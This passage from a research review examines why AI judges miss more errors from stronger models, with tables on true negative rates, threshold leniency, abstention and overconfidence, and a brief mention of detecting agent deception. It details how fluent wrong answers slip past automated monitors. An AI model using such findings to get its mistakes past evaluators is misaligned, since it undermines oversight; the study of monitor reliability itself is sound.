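To check whether this was typical, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and failure to reach a conclusion. Stronger models had these flaws in a smaller share of their wrong answers. GPT-4.1-mini may have overlooked flaws in well-written answers. But the researchers told it that every answer was wrong and asked about only one kind of flaw at a time, which is easier than judging correctness.

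When the surface flaws disappear, the judge has to rely more on its own solution, which fails if the judge makes the same mistake as the evaluated model. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks the same wrong one. It rejects every correct answer because none matches its own. If the evaluated model's wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, the judge accepts the half that match its choice. Its true positive rate is 0 and its true negative rate is 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why judges scored below chance on hard reasoning problems. The true negative rate would be even lower if the evaluated model preferred the same wrong option as the judge.

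Models share many mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a study of how to pick the best of many attempts, found that a third of the wrong answers to 500 competition maths problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. The models writing the answers also struggled with the same problems. The success rates of two small models, one from Meta and one from Google, correlated at 0.80 across individual problems.

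Training can also make mistakes more convincing. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the reasoning that accompanies an answer helps a reader tell if the answer is right. The readers were three small commercial models, which gave a yes-or-no verdict on the answer alone and again after seeing the reasoning. The researchers divided the answers into four groups, by whether they were right or wrong and whether they were easy or hard to judge from the answer alone. They then averaged the readers' accuracy across the groups with equal weight, so that a model couldn't score well merely because most of its answers were correct.

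Zhu and colleagues tested Tulu3.1-8B, an open model, on school arithmetic problems at successive stages of its training. They looked at wrong answers that readers had accepted when they saw only the answer. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, readers rejected 71.7% of these once they saw the model's reasoning. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, they rejected 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DPO made all the model's answers more fluent and so removed cues that had given the wrong ones away.

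A similar pattern appeared across seven models, from small open ones to Grok-4, on five benchmarks. The most accurate models tended to have the least helpful reasoning, and the loss was concentrated on wrong answers. This comparison is limited, though, because each benchmark contributed 200 questions, so a model that gets 95% of them right leaves only ten wrong answers to study.

People didn't do much better than the AI readers. In a separate test, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition maths problems with 83.6% accuracy when they didn't see the reasoning and 80.9% when they did. Rewriting the reasoning in a different style or adding careful statements of confidence didn't reliably help readers either. New information did help, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem. This fits the idea that readers can't find a coherent mistake by reading the answer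 alone.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

Many developers train a model specifically to judge instead of using a general one. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to such judges when newer models arrive. They trained three open models as judges on pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer from the same model. One set of pairs came from weak models, which solved 17% to 26% of a collection of olympiad-style maths problems, and the other from strong models, which solved 42% to 50%. Both sets covered the same questions, so question difficulty couldn't explain a difference in results.

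A judge scored a point only if it picked the right answer in both orders, because judges often favour whichever answer comes first. Guessing would score 25%. The table shows the percentage scores on maths questions that the judges hadn't seen in training. The study used three training methods, and the trained judges in the table are from the one that combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO.

| Judge | Untrained: weak / strong models' answers | Trained on weak models: weak / strong models' answers | Trained on strong models: strong models' answers |
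|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 / 27.8 | 58.5 / 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 / 29.1 | 56.7 / 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 / 38.0 | 71.4 / 65.2 | 71.1 |

Every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, whatever the training method. The loss was 0.9 to 6.2 points in maths and 0.1 to 1.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions in many subjects. Judges seem to lose more on reasoning than on knowledge, perhaps because a long argument gives a capable model more room to be wrong while staying coherent.

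The untrained judges also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points in maths. They had never trained specifically on weak models' answers, so outdated training can't fully explain the drop. Right and wrong answers are also harder to tell apart when a stronger model writes both.

Retraining judges on strong models' answers recovered between 0.3 and 7.6 points in maths. In the study's table, Ministral-8B gained the most, rising from 53.3 to 60.9. In the text, Singh and colleagues attribute the largest gain to Mistral-24B trained with DPO, but their scores show that judge gaining only 4.4 points. The retrained judges lost at most 3.3 points on weak models' answers, and some improved. Giving an existing judge one further round of training on strong models' answers helped less. With DPO, the three judges gained 3.3, 0 and 0.7 points from the extra round, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 when they were trained on strong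 models' answers from the beginning.

In some cases, new questions hurt judge performance more than new models did. Mistral-24B, trained and tested on strong models' answers, scored 81.3% on fresh answers to questions from its training and 71.1% on unseen questions. An operator who changes the evaluated model and the test questions together could therefore blame the new model for a drop caused mostly by the questions.

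### Why overall accuracy and abstention can both look better

A judge's true negative rate can fall while its overall accuracy rises, which makes the fall easy to miss. The following example uses an invented judge whose rates move in the direction that Zhou and colleagues found, though less sharply than Qwen2.5-72B's.

| Per 2,000 answers (illustrative) | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
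| Correct and accepted | 850 | 1,564 |
| Correct but rejected | 150 | 136 |
| Wrong and rejected | 700 | 105 |
| Wrong but accepted | 300 | 195 |
| Share of answers that are correct | 50% | 85% |
| True positive rate | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| True negative rate | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Judge's accuracy | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Share of errors missed | 30% | 65% |

With these figures, accuracy couldn't fall below its starting point, however few mistakes the judge caught. If it caught none of the stronger model's mistakes, it would still be right about the 1,564 correct answers it accepts, or 78.2% of the total. An operator who tracks accuracy alone couldn't tell that the judge was getting worse at catching mistakes, even by checking every verdict against the right answer.

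The judge's rejections have also become less useful. When it evaluated the weaker model, 82% of the answers it rejected were wrong, compared with only 44% for the stronger model. Someone reviewing the stronger model's rejected answers would find that most were correct and might reasonably conclude that the judge is too strict, even though it misses two-thirds of the errors.

Abstention could fall at the same time. Suppose 25% of the judge's rejections and 5% of its acceptances fall below the confidence threshold. It rejects 42.5% of the weaker model's answers, which gives an abstention rate of 13.5%. It rejects only about 12% of the stronger model's answers, and the abstention rate drops to 7.4%. The rate drops because the judge rejects fewer answers, while its confidence in each type of verdict stays the same.

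If the judge is instead less confident in its acceptances, with 5% of rejections and 25% of acceptances below the threshold, abstention rises from 16.5% to 22.6%. The judge has got worse at catching errors, but most of this rise comes from the model being right more often. If the true negative rate had stayed at 0.70, the judge would reject 17.3% of the stronger model's answers and abstention would still rise to 21.5%.

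Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict may make matters worse. If each wrong answer has a chance f of fooling the judge on each independent attempt, the chance that it fools at least two out of three is

3f² − 2f³.

Let f be the chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer. A majority vote of three independent judgments accepts wrong answers less often than a single judgment when f is below one half, and more often when f is above it. In the example, the judge accepts 30% of the weaker model's wrong answers, and voting lowers that to 22%. It accepts 65% of the stronger model's wrong answers, and voting raises that to 72%. Voting also raises the acceptance rate of correct answers from 92% to 98%. Accepted answers become less reliable when voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers. For the stronger model the factors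 are 1.10 and 1.07, so reliability falls slightly. Iyengar derives this condition and found that real AI judges met it on the competition maths problems but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### How much a stricter threshold can recover

The true negative rate can fall because the judge has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, or because it separates them equally well but has become more lenient. Iyengar's study points to leniency in verifiers that give a score. Earlier researchers had found that unit tests, which are automatic checks on code, accept more wrong programs from stronger models. Iyengar confirmed the rise on three sets of programming tasks and concluded that, for verifiers that give a score, it results from where the threshold is set.

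Suppose a judge scores each answer and accepts those that score at least 1. For the weaker model, the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves centered at 2 and 0 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. The same judge then scores a stronger model's answers.

| Illustrative case | Threshold | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
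| Stronger model, all scores 1 point higher | 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Same model, stricter threshold | 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Stronger model, only wrong answers' scores 1 point higher | 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Same model, stricter threshold | 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

If the judge's scores rise equally for correct and wrong answers, perhaps because everything the stronger model writes is more polished, a stricter threshold restores the judge's earlier rates of missing errors and rejecting correct answers. If only the wrong answers score higher, no threshold can restore both rates, and the operator has to choose between missing more errors and rejecting more correct answers.

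When all scores rise, the abstention rate can fall even as the judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers. Suppose the operator withholds any verdict whose score is within half a point of the threshold, and the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 85%. The abstention rate falls from 24% to 11% because most scores have moved away from the threshold, while the true negative rate falls from 0.84 to 0.50.

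Zhou and colleagues' results fit either explanation. Their judges returned only "correct" or "incorrect", so there was no score threshold to adjust, but such judges can still be lenient or strict. Under the same bell curves, leniency alone would explain Qwen2.5-72B's drop from 0.68 to 0.17 if its true positive rate had risen from 0.80 to 0.99. True positive rates did climb towards 1 in that experiment, so this is plausible.

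Singh and colleagues' results help to separate leniency from a loss of discrimination, because pairwise comparison has no threshold. If the right and wrong answers in a pair both look a little better than before, their order doesn't change. The judges still did worse on the stronger models' pairs, so they had lost some ability to tell right from wrong. That loss was only a few points, much smaller than the drop in Zhou and colleagues' true negative rates, though the two studies used different judges and models and their measures aren't directly comparable. Together, the results suggest that leniency accounts for much of the fall in errors caught and that a smaller loss of discrimination also contributes.

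The judge in the base-rate example has both problems. Under the bell-curve assumption, a stricter threshold that returned its true positive rate to 0.85 would raise its true negative rate from 0.35 to about 0.49, well short of the original 0.70. Correct answers that the judge rejects would rise from 6.8% to 12.8% of all answers, and its accuracy would fall from 83.5% to about 80%. Because 85% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepted everything would be right 85% of the time. Under the same assumption, the most accurate threshold is more lenient than the current one. It would give an accuracy of about 86% but reject only about 12% of the wrong answers.

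A judge that is too lenient stays too lenient until someone sets a new threshold. Doing so requires answers from the new model that have been labelled as correct, and an operator who relies on the abstention rate as a warning may have no reason to collect them.

### Evidence that judges can keep up

The evidence from agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, is less clear. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude-4.5-Opus judge agents built on seven models. In one set of tests, the judge was right about 62.0%, 60.1%, 52.5% and 56.6% of the time for Qwen-2.5 agents with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. It was less accurate on the two larger agents than on the two smaller ones, but its accuracy didn't fall steadily with size. The judge did best, at 72.2%, on an agent built on Claude-4.5-Sonnet, one of the strongest models in the test.

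These figures have other weaknesses as evidence about outgrown judges. They are overall accuracies, so they shift with the share of each agent's runs that are acceptable, as in the base-rate example. The reference verdicts also came from a majority vote of three leading models, including Claude-4.5-Opus itself, so a mistake that all three share would count as correct.

The same study suggests that a weak judge can sometimes check a much stronger model. Its method has a language model answer small factual questions about what the agent did, and a logic program combines the answers. In the study's example, a user asks for a trip to Paris within a budget of $800, with the hotel booking starting the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from 15 March for a flight that lands on 16 March. A judge reading the whole record could overlook the one-day gap, but the program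 compares the two dates and rejects the booking. With this method, a judge with 7 billion parameters was more than 90% accurate at detecting deception by agents with 72 billion. The method depends on requirements that break down into simple checks, so it is less useful for an argument that fails because it omits a case.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a more direct success for AI judges. The researchers tested whether a benchmark that the best models already solve could still tell new models apart. For each half-year, they collected the questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. Judges compared pairs of correct solutions to those questions, and the researchers used the results to predict each new model's performance on harder questions.

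For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions' average squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as capable as the average earlier one. All the solutions were correct, so the predictions relied on how the models solved the problems. Hiding the models' reasoning made the error roughly three or more times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science.

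The judges were less reliable when new models worked differently from earlier ones. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and write out long chains of thought before answering. In maths and science, the predictions were no better than the simple assumption in four of the ten half-years tested.

These results show that AI judges can recognise a more capable model, at least when it resembles earlier ones. They don't show that the judges can find its mistakes, because the researchers removed every wrong solution beforehand. A judge could rank ten models perfectly by the quality of their correct solutions and still accept most of their wrong answers. But an operator could use the ranking as a sign that the evaluated model has become much stronger and that the judge's error rates need measuring again.

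### What the experiments recorded about confidence

The experiments that show judges missing more errors provide almost no evidence about abstention, because few recorded how sure the judges were. Zhou and colleagues kept only the verdicts. They counted a missing or invalid verdict, such as when a judge ran out of space while reasoning, as half an acceptance and half a rejection, so the two rates don't show whether judges hesitated and left verdicts unfinished. Singh and colleagues made their judges choose A or B, and Zhu and colleagues asked readers only whether each answer was correct. The agent study measured how often the verdicts agreed with the panel of leading models.

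Iyengar's scored verifiers come closest to recording confidence, since the distance between a score and the threshold could measure it. But Iyengar used the scores to choose among answers and set thresholds, not to test whether verifiers have low confidence when judging a stronger model's mistakes. The saturation study reports an uncertainty for each prediction, but the researchers calculated it from how well their method had worked on earlier models, so it doesn't measure the judge's confidence in a comparison.

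## Whether judges abstain more or lose confidence when they are wrong

Some other studies gave judges an "abstain" label, which they rarely used. Others recorded the judge's confidence in each verdict. That confidence gave some indication of which verdicts were wrong, but how much varied widely with the judge and the material.

### Judges rarely use the option to abstain

Philipp and colleagues ran the most direct test, letting physicians and AI judges abstain on the same medical answers. Their benchmark, MedQADE, contains 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use to revise for exams. Five language models answered every question, and nine judges labelled all 19,000 answers. All ten physicians labelled the answers to 200 core questions. Two physicians labelled the answers to each of the other questions, and the tenth physician gave a further rating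 when the two disagreed. The physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard, and the researchers sorted the questions into four groups by average rating.

The table shows how often some of these raters abstained. Agreement is the share of labels on the core questions that matched the physicians' majority, excluding abstentions. Each physician's labels are compared with those of the other nine.

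| Rater | Agreement | Easiest questions | Second group | Third group | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median abstention) | 88.3% | 2.68% | 4.73% | 5.97% | 13.74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 84.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.0% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.21% | 1.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.8% | 4.86% | 3.71% | 3.57% | 3.62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.2% | 5.26% | 7.65% | 6.99% | 7.50% |

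The physicians' median abstention rate rose fivefold from the easiest questions to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. GPT-5 Nano came closest to the physicians' pattern, but it abstained on only 11 of the 800 answers to the hardest questions. The two small models that agreed least with the physicians abstained most, and one of them, Qwen3-4B, abstained more often on the easiest questions than on the hardest.

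GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 15% of the core answers. It gave a verdict in all of these cases, so an operator who sent only abstentions to a physician would have sent none of them. Some of the mistakes were probably systematic, because four of the five models that both answered questions and judged answers marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did.

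It isn't clear, though, that the judges should have abstained more. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, yet it matched the physicians' majority about as often as an individual physician did. Like the physicians, the judges saw the flashcard's reference answer, which can make a hard question easy to grade. The physicians still abstained more on hard questions, but Philipp and colleagues don't report how often the judges were wrong on them. If the judges were as accurate on those questions as on the rest, a flat abstention rate would be appropriate.

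The wording of the prompt may also have discouraged abstention. The abstention label covered only a lack of medical expertise, but the judges' prompt began by telling them that they were medically knowledgeable and experienced in marking exams. The physicians' instructions had no such opening.

The difficulty ratings are a loose substitute for the gap between the evaluated model and its judge. Physicians agreed only weakly about which questions were hard, scoring 0.208 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings did capture some real difficulty, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate of the five answering models, got 75.9% of the easiest questions right and 47.3% of the hardest. But a hard question tests the judge differently than a convincing wrong answer to an ordinary question does.

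A more extreme test removes the evidence that a judge needs. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models that accept both images and text. The models graded answers to questions about images on a scale from 1 to 10, then graded the same answers again with each image replaced by a black one. A judge that can't see the image can't confirm the answer, so its score should fall. The paper measures the average fall as a share of the largest possible fall, where 0 means that the scores stayed the same and 1 means that they all dropped to the minimum.

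The result was 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.19 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for GPT-4.1 mini. At 0.19, an answer that scored 9 with the image would still score about 7.5 without it. When Lee and colleagues removed the question as well, GPT-5.1's result barely changed, at 0.20. Reasoning before scoring helped. Without it, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.68 to 0.54, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 0.39 to 0.11.

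The same judges were very good at spotting when an answer didn't match the question. When the researchers swapped in an unrelated question, every commercial model's score fell by at least 92% of the possible amount. But a judge may give a high score when something it needs is missing. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch contradictions but tend to miss overlooked cases. The comparison is imperfect because a low score can mean either that the answer is wrong or that the judge can't tell.

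### Confidence stays high when accuracy is low

A judge that never chooses "abstain" may still report lower confidence in doubtful verdicts. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. For each pair, the judges chose an answer and stated their confidence.

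The table shows six of the judges. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate, in percentage points. A judge's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than this, so its accuracy plus its calibration error is the highest average confidence it could have had. If the judge is overconfident at every confidence level, the sum is its exact average confidence.

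| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 89.2% |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 | 90.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 89.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 94.5% |

Accuracy ranges from 77% to 20%, but the sum varies little. It is between 82% and 95% for 13 of the 14 judges and 70% for the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tian and colleagues report that most of the judges were overconfident, so these sums are probably close to the judges' actual average confidence. An operator who saw only the stated confidences would have had little idea which judges were accurate.

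Other ways of measuring confidence gave similar results. Tian and colleagues also asked each judge the same question ten times and counted how often the verdicts agreed. Separately, they calculated the probability the model assigned to its choice. GPT-4o's calibration error was 39 points with stated confidence, 47 with repeated questions and 45 with probabilities. A weak judge can therefore repeat the same wrong verdict.

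The calibration errors are probably too large. An accuracy of 20% on a choice between two answers is much worse than guessing, so the scoring must have required more than one right choice, perhaps the right verdict in both orders. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) scored single verdicts on what appear to be the same pairs, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each did more than 8 points better there than in the other study. Strict scoring would exaggerate overconfidence, but it wouldn't explain why average confidence was so similar across the judges, because it lowers accuracy and raises calibration error by the same amount.

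Newer judges are overconfident too. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, gave six judges 9,852 responses and asked whether each contained a particular type of error, such as a false fact, a claim the source didn't support or a contradiction. Five were decision models, like those Saeed and colleagues tested, and the sixth was gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.04 to 0.12 for four of the decision models, by 0.18 for the fifth (gpt-6-luna) and by 0.16 for gpt-6-sol.

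The dataset explained 58% of the variation in how far decision models' confidence exceeded their accuracy, while the choice of model explained 15%. This gap averaged 0.07 for claims that contradicted their source and 0.14 for responses that broke their instructions. A correction that an operator works out on one kind of material may therefore fail on another. On unsupported claims, gpt-6-luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95, so confidence in that range was no reason to trust its verdict.

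Faulty labels may explain some of this. Li and colleagues had a person recheck disputed labels in part of HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark. GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the supplied labels on 32 of 240 answers, but after the recheck, only 4 of these counted as mistakes by the model. A good judge can look badly overconfident if it is confident and correct but the benchmark's label is wrong. Liu and colleagues used other datasets and kept the original labels, so it is uncertain what share of the errors they counted were real.

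In *K-Bench*, by Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, no trusted labels exist at all.

K-Dense runs a platform where scientists give tasks to AI agents. Its researchers took 178 real requests from the platform, ran each with nine models, and had three judges assess all 1,602 results. Each judge scored the work, said whether the scientist would be satisfied without any follow-up, and gave its confidence in the whole assessment. The judges gave a confidence below 0.7 in only 72 of the 4,806 assessments, or 1.5%.

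On 560 of the 1,602 results, the three judges disagreed about whether the scientist would be satisfied. At least one verdict on each of these results must be wrong, so at least 560 of the 4,806 verdicts, or 11.7%, were wrong. A confidence threshold of 0.7 would have withheld at most 72 of the wrong verdicts.

That doesn't prove overconfidence, because the judges' average confidences of 0.92, 0.86 and 0.83 imply that about 13% of verdicts were wrong, slightly more than the minimum of 11.7%. But the true error rate equals that minimum only if the majority was right every time the judges split and the judges were never all wrong together. AI judges often share mistakes, so the true rate is probably well above 13%, though it remains unknown because nobody asked the scientists.

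Confidence didn't identify the dissenting judge either. In 335 cases, two judges accepted a result and one rejected it. gpt-5.6-sol, the most confident of the three, was the one that rejected it in 311 of those cases. It may have been right, but its confidence isn't enough to show that.

### How well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones

The invented judge B showed that a threshold can work well even when the judge is badly calibrated. Researchers usually report discrimination as AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of errors a threshold catches against the share of right verdicts it withholds. On this measure, judge B scored 1 and judge A scored 0.56, barely better than a coin flip.

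The best evidence that confidence can help identify errors comes from Li and colleagues, who tested JEV, a decision model from TypeSafe AI. They used the probability of JEV's chosen option as its confidence. For pairs of answers, they ran it in both orders and averaged the probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.88 on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, 0.83 on HaluEval, and 0.73 on the harder JudgeBench. Across all three benchmarks, JEV was right on 55% of the 214 cases where its confidence was below 0.6, and on 98% of the 2,332 where its confidence was 1.

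Liu and colleagues found weaker discrimination, with the five decision models averaging between 0.67 and 0.73 across the types of hallucination. Averaged over the models, discrimination was highest for fabricated facts (0.75) and lowest for broken instructions (0.64), where the models were also most overconfident.

AUROC covers every possible threshold, but an operator has to pick one. The effect of a particular threshold follows from

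delivered error rate = overall error rate × (share of errors at or above the threshold) / (share of verdicts at or above the threshold).

The table applies this to a threshold of 0.9. The rows for hallucinations are approximate because they combine results from several datasets.

| Judge and material | Verdicts at 0.9 or above | Errors at 0.9 or above | Delivered error rate as a share of the overall rate |
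|---|---|---|---|
| JEV, RewardBench | 75% | 19% | 0.25 |
| JEV, JudgeBench | 35% | 11% | 0.31 |
| clef, hallucinations | 25% | 10% | 0.40 |
| gpt-6-luna, hallucinations | 65% | 47% | 0.72 |
| gpt-6-sol, hallucinations | 88% | 69% | 0.78 |

With JEV, the threshold cuts the error rate by two-thirds to three-quarters, although on JudgeBench it withholds 65% of the verdicts to do so. With gpt-6-sol, it withholds 12% of verdicts and cuts the error rate by only about a fifth. The withheld verdicts are about three times as likely to be wrong as the delivered ones, so confidence helps identify errors, but most of the wrong verdicts have confidence above the threshold.

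A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily make a smaller share of its errors with high confidence. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often than JEV (87.4% against 78.6%), but it made 68% of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or above. GPT-6 Astra was right 93.1% of the time and made 25% of its errors at that level. Its AUROC was 0.91, well above JEV's, though that figure rests on only 24 errors. So a judge's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones well, even on hard questions.

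Some confident errors can be found without labels. If a judge changes its choice when the same two answers appear in the opposite order, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong. JEV did this on 95 of 1,850 pairs, but its original confidence was 0.9 or above on only three of them. None of GPT-6 Astra's 23 reversals had a confidence that high. But 70% of Qwen3.5-27B's reversals did, as did 64% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so a threshold of 0.9 would have let most of them through.

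Recalibration can't fix poor discrimination. The usual method, temperature scaling, uses a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. For a choice between two options, this leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, so it doesn't help separate errors from right verdicts. It can also fail to improve calibration. When Li and colleagues fitted the number on a small labelled set and applied it to new cases, JEV's probabilities became more accurate on HaluEval but less accurate on RewardBench and JudgeBench. The best setting made JEV more confident on RewardBench and less confident on the other two benchmarks.

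### Where the signal weakens or disappears

Confidence is least useful when a task is beyond the judge. Li and colleagues had JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 look for hallucinations in 200 general responses, half of which contained one according to human labels, without any source to check them against. The judges agreed with the labels on 53.5%, 54.0% and 56.0% of the responses, little better than guessing, but their average confidences were 0.91, 0.94 and 0.96. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. On summaries that came with their source documents, the judges agreed with the labels about 70% of the time.

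The labels for the general responses may be unreliable, as many of the disputed HaluEval labels were, which would push accuracy towards 50% whatever the judges did. If the labels are sound, the judges should abstain on nearly everything here, yet a confidence threshold of 0.7 or 0.8 would probably withhold few of their verdicts.

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) studied a weaker judge in more detail. CLM is an open model with 8 billion parameters that picks the answer whose numerical representation is most similar to the question's. It was right on 47.5% of pairs in JudgeBench and 50.8% of pairs in RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors despite differences in style. Both results are indistinguishable from guessing. On HaluEval it gave the same verdict every time. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by between 0.235 and 0.401, depending on the benchmark. On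 RM-Bench, its average confidence was about 0.85 even though its accuracy was indistinguishable from guessing.

Recalibrating on labelled examples brought CLM's confidence much closer to its accuracy, with a calibration error of at most 0.062. But its AUROC was only about 0.6 on the benchmarks where it did better than chance, and about 0.5 on RM-Bench and HaluEval, where it didn't. Nandakishore then paired CLM with a stronger judge and chose thresholds that kept the pair's accuracy close to that of the stronger judge alone. These thresholds sent between 92% and 100% of cases to the stronger judge.

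Abstention can show that a judge is useless, but in this study that information came from the labelled examples, while the raw confidences suggested a fairly good judge. CLM is an unusual design and the study has a single author, so it is better evidence of what happens when a judge performs at chance than of how ordinary judges come to perform that badly.

A judge usually keeps some ability to evaluate stronger models, but their mistakes are harder to spot because the answers are better written. RM-Bench comes close to isolating this effect because it includes right and wrong answers to each question in several styles. Li and colleagues compared pairs in which both answers had the same style with pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborate. JEV's accuracy was 85.4% on the first kind and 76.6% on the second, and its AUROC was 0.84 and 0.76. At the same confidence, it also made more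 errors on the second kind.

| JEV's confidence | Wrong verdicts, same style | Wrong verdicts, wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 7 of 136 (5%) | 26 of 151 (17%) |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 13 of 249 (5%) | 26 of 215 (12%) |

An operator can't see this part of the error rate from the judge's confidence. At a confidence of 0.92, a verdict was about three times as likely to be wrong when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. The effect was smaller at 0.99 or above, where JEV was wrong on 5 of 354 such pairs. A threshold of 0.99 would therefore have caught most of these errors, but it would have withheld 76% of the verdicts.

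GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1% on the same comparison. Polished wrong answers are therefore mainly a problem for judges that are already too weak for the task.

### What happens when the evaluated model changes

The ideal experiment would give one judge several models' answers to the same questions, from weak models to strong ones, and record its verdicts, its confidence and the right answers. Zhou and colleagues did all of this except record confidence. Philipp and colleagues collected all the data needed, with five evaluated models ranging from 17.8% to 66.0% accuracy, but they report abstention only by question difficulty. They plan to release the judges' verdicts, so abstention rates for each evaluated model could be calculated later. Only Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B would provide much data, with 804 and 1,218 abstentions. Each of the other judges abstained fewer than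 100 times.

K-Bench evaluated nine models of very different strengths and recorded the judges' confidence in every assessment, but it had no right answers to check the assessments against. The judges tended to be less confident when they gave higher scores (correlation −0.34). This suggests that their confidence would fall as the evaluated models improved, and that they would abstain more often if the confidence threshold were high enough.

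Such a rise wouldn't necessarily mean that the judges were making more mistakes. Almost half of the results in K-Bench had no output file, and the agent's run was cut short in 16%. A judge can be sure that such work is inadequate. As models improve, these obvious failures disappear and the judge has to decide whether finished work is good enough, which is less certain even when its verdict is right. Similarly, the judge in the earlier example was less confident when it accepted work than when it rejected it, so abstention rose mostly because the evaluated model was right more often.

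Li and colleagues come closest to measuring errors and abstention together as the material changes. At a threshold of 0.9, JEV would withhold 25% of its verdicts on RewardBench and 65% on JudgeBench. Its error rate over all verdicts was about 7% on RewardBench and 18% on JudgeBench, so abstention rose with errors, as an operator would want. The error rate among delivered verdicts also rose, from 1.8% to 5.7%. However, the two benchmarks contain different questions, so the comparison shows how JEV responds to harder tasks rather than to a stronger model.

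Another comparison from the same study keeps the type of task fixed. JudgeBench has two sets of pairs, which appear to be named after the model that wrote the answers, GPT-4o or a Claude model. On 270 of the GPT-4o pairs, JEV was right 81.3% of the time and would have withheld 64.8% of its verdicts at a threshold of 0.9. On 170 of the Claude pairs, it was right 70.9% of the time and would have withheld 62.9%. Its error rate over all verdicts was more than 50% higher on the Claude pairs, but its abstention rate was slightly lower.

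The verdicts JEV delivered may have been no less accurate on the Claude pairs than on the GPT-4o pairs. It delivered 95 verdicts on the GPT-4o pairs, of which about 5 (5%) were wrong, and 63 on the Claude pairs, of which between 2 and 11 (3% to 17%) were wrong. The upper limit is the total number of errors left after the withheld cases were sent to GPT-6 Astra, and the lower limit is the difference between that total and the 9 errors GPT-6 Astra made alone. Most of the additional errors fell below the threshold, where a stronger judge could correct them, but the abstention rate did not show that there were more of them.

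This evidence comes from only one judge and two fairly small sets of pairs. A 10-point gap in accuracy is unlikely to be chance with samples of this size, but the sets may differ in their questions as well as in the model that wrote the pairs, and Li and colleagues don't establish which model was stronger. GPT-6 Astra was about equally accurate on both sets, so the Claude pairs weren't harder for every judge.

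JEV's abstention rate therefore rose sharply when the tasks became harder, but not when the answers came from another model, even though JEV made more mistakes on those answers. When the wrong answers were more elaborate, JEV made more errors at the same confidence. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes on the same problems contain fewer visible flaws, so upgrading the evaluated model resembles changing the answers more than changing the tasks. If other judges behave like JEV, an upgrade with the same questions will probably raise the abstention rate less than the error rate, and may not change the abstention rate at all.

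## What happens to abstention when a model is trained against the judge

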